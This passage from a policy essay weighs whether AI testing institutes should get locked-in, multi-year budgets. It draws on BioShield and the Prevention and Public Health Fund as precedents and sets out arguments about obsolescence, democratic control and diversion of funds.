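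The main American proposals for the centre in 2026, including the White House's request and Obernolte's bill, all rely on appropriations. Europe has come closer to charging for AI tests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act under which it would assess certain high-risk AI systems before they went on sale and charge their makers. The EU already charges the largest online platforms an annual supervision fee under a separate law. Both fees involve legal obligations that the American and British institutes can't yet impose on developers.

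### The case against locking money in

Money locked in for one purpose can outlast the reason for it. BioShield's reserve reflected the fears of 2001, and about 90 percent of the money HHS committed from it went to anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin. HHS bought nothing for eight other threats on the government's list. A reserve that nobody could touch would also have prevented some diversions that were probably improvements. Congress moved the $137 million to pandemic flu in March 2009, a month before H1N1 emerged, and other diverted money funded BARDA's development work, which produced candidates for BioShield to buy later.

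AI changes faster than the list of biological weapons does. A ten-year fund created in 2023 might have committed an institute to testing chatbots when it needed to study agents that act for days without supervision. A budget secured for a decade also reduces the pressure to drop tests that are no longer useful.

Fixing budgets in advance also raises a democratic objection, because voters who elect a new government expect it to be able to change how it spends their money, and every sum an earlier legislature has fixed reduces that freedom. Joe Pitts, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on health, called the Prevention and Public Health Fund "a slush fund" that the health secretary could spend without oversight from Congress. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities replied in *The Spurious Rationale for Killing the Public Health Fund* that Congress had controlled the money in detail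 since 2014. Pitts was wrong about how the fund worked by then, but the 2013 diversion of money to insurance enrolment showed why legislators might want that control.

The objection is weaker for arrangements that a new government can undo openly. Requiring a vote to end a programme still lets voters get their way, but it forces someone to defend the decision. This protects programmes better against neglect than against deliberate reversal, and it is reasonable for a democracy to treat the two differently.

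A secure budget can also help a government use an institute for other purposes. If the US centre had a guaranteed $100 million a year, officials could spend it on promoting American AI or on tests that nobody outside government sees. Anyone designing durable funding therefore has to specify some of the work as well as the amount. For example, a law could require the centre to test the most capable models and publish at least a summary of the results, while letting its staff choose the tests. A time limit like the one on drug fees would make Congress reconsider both the money and the task every five years.
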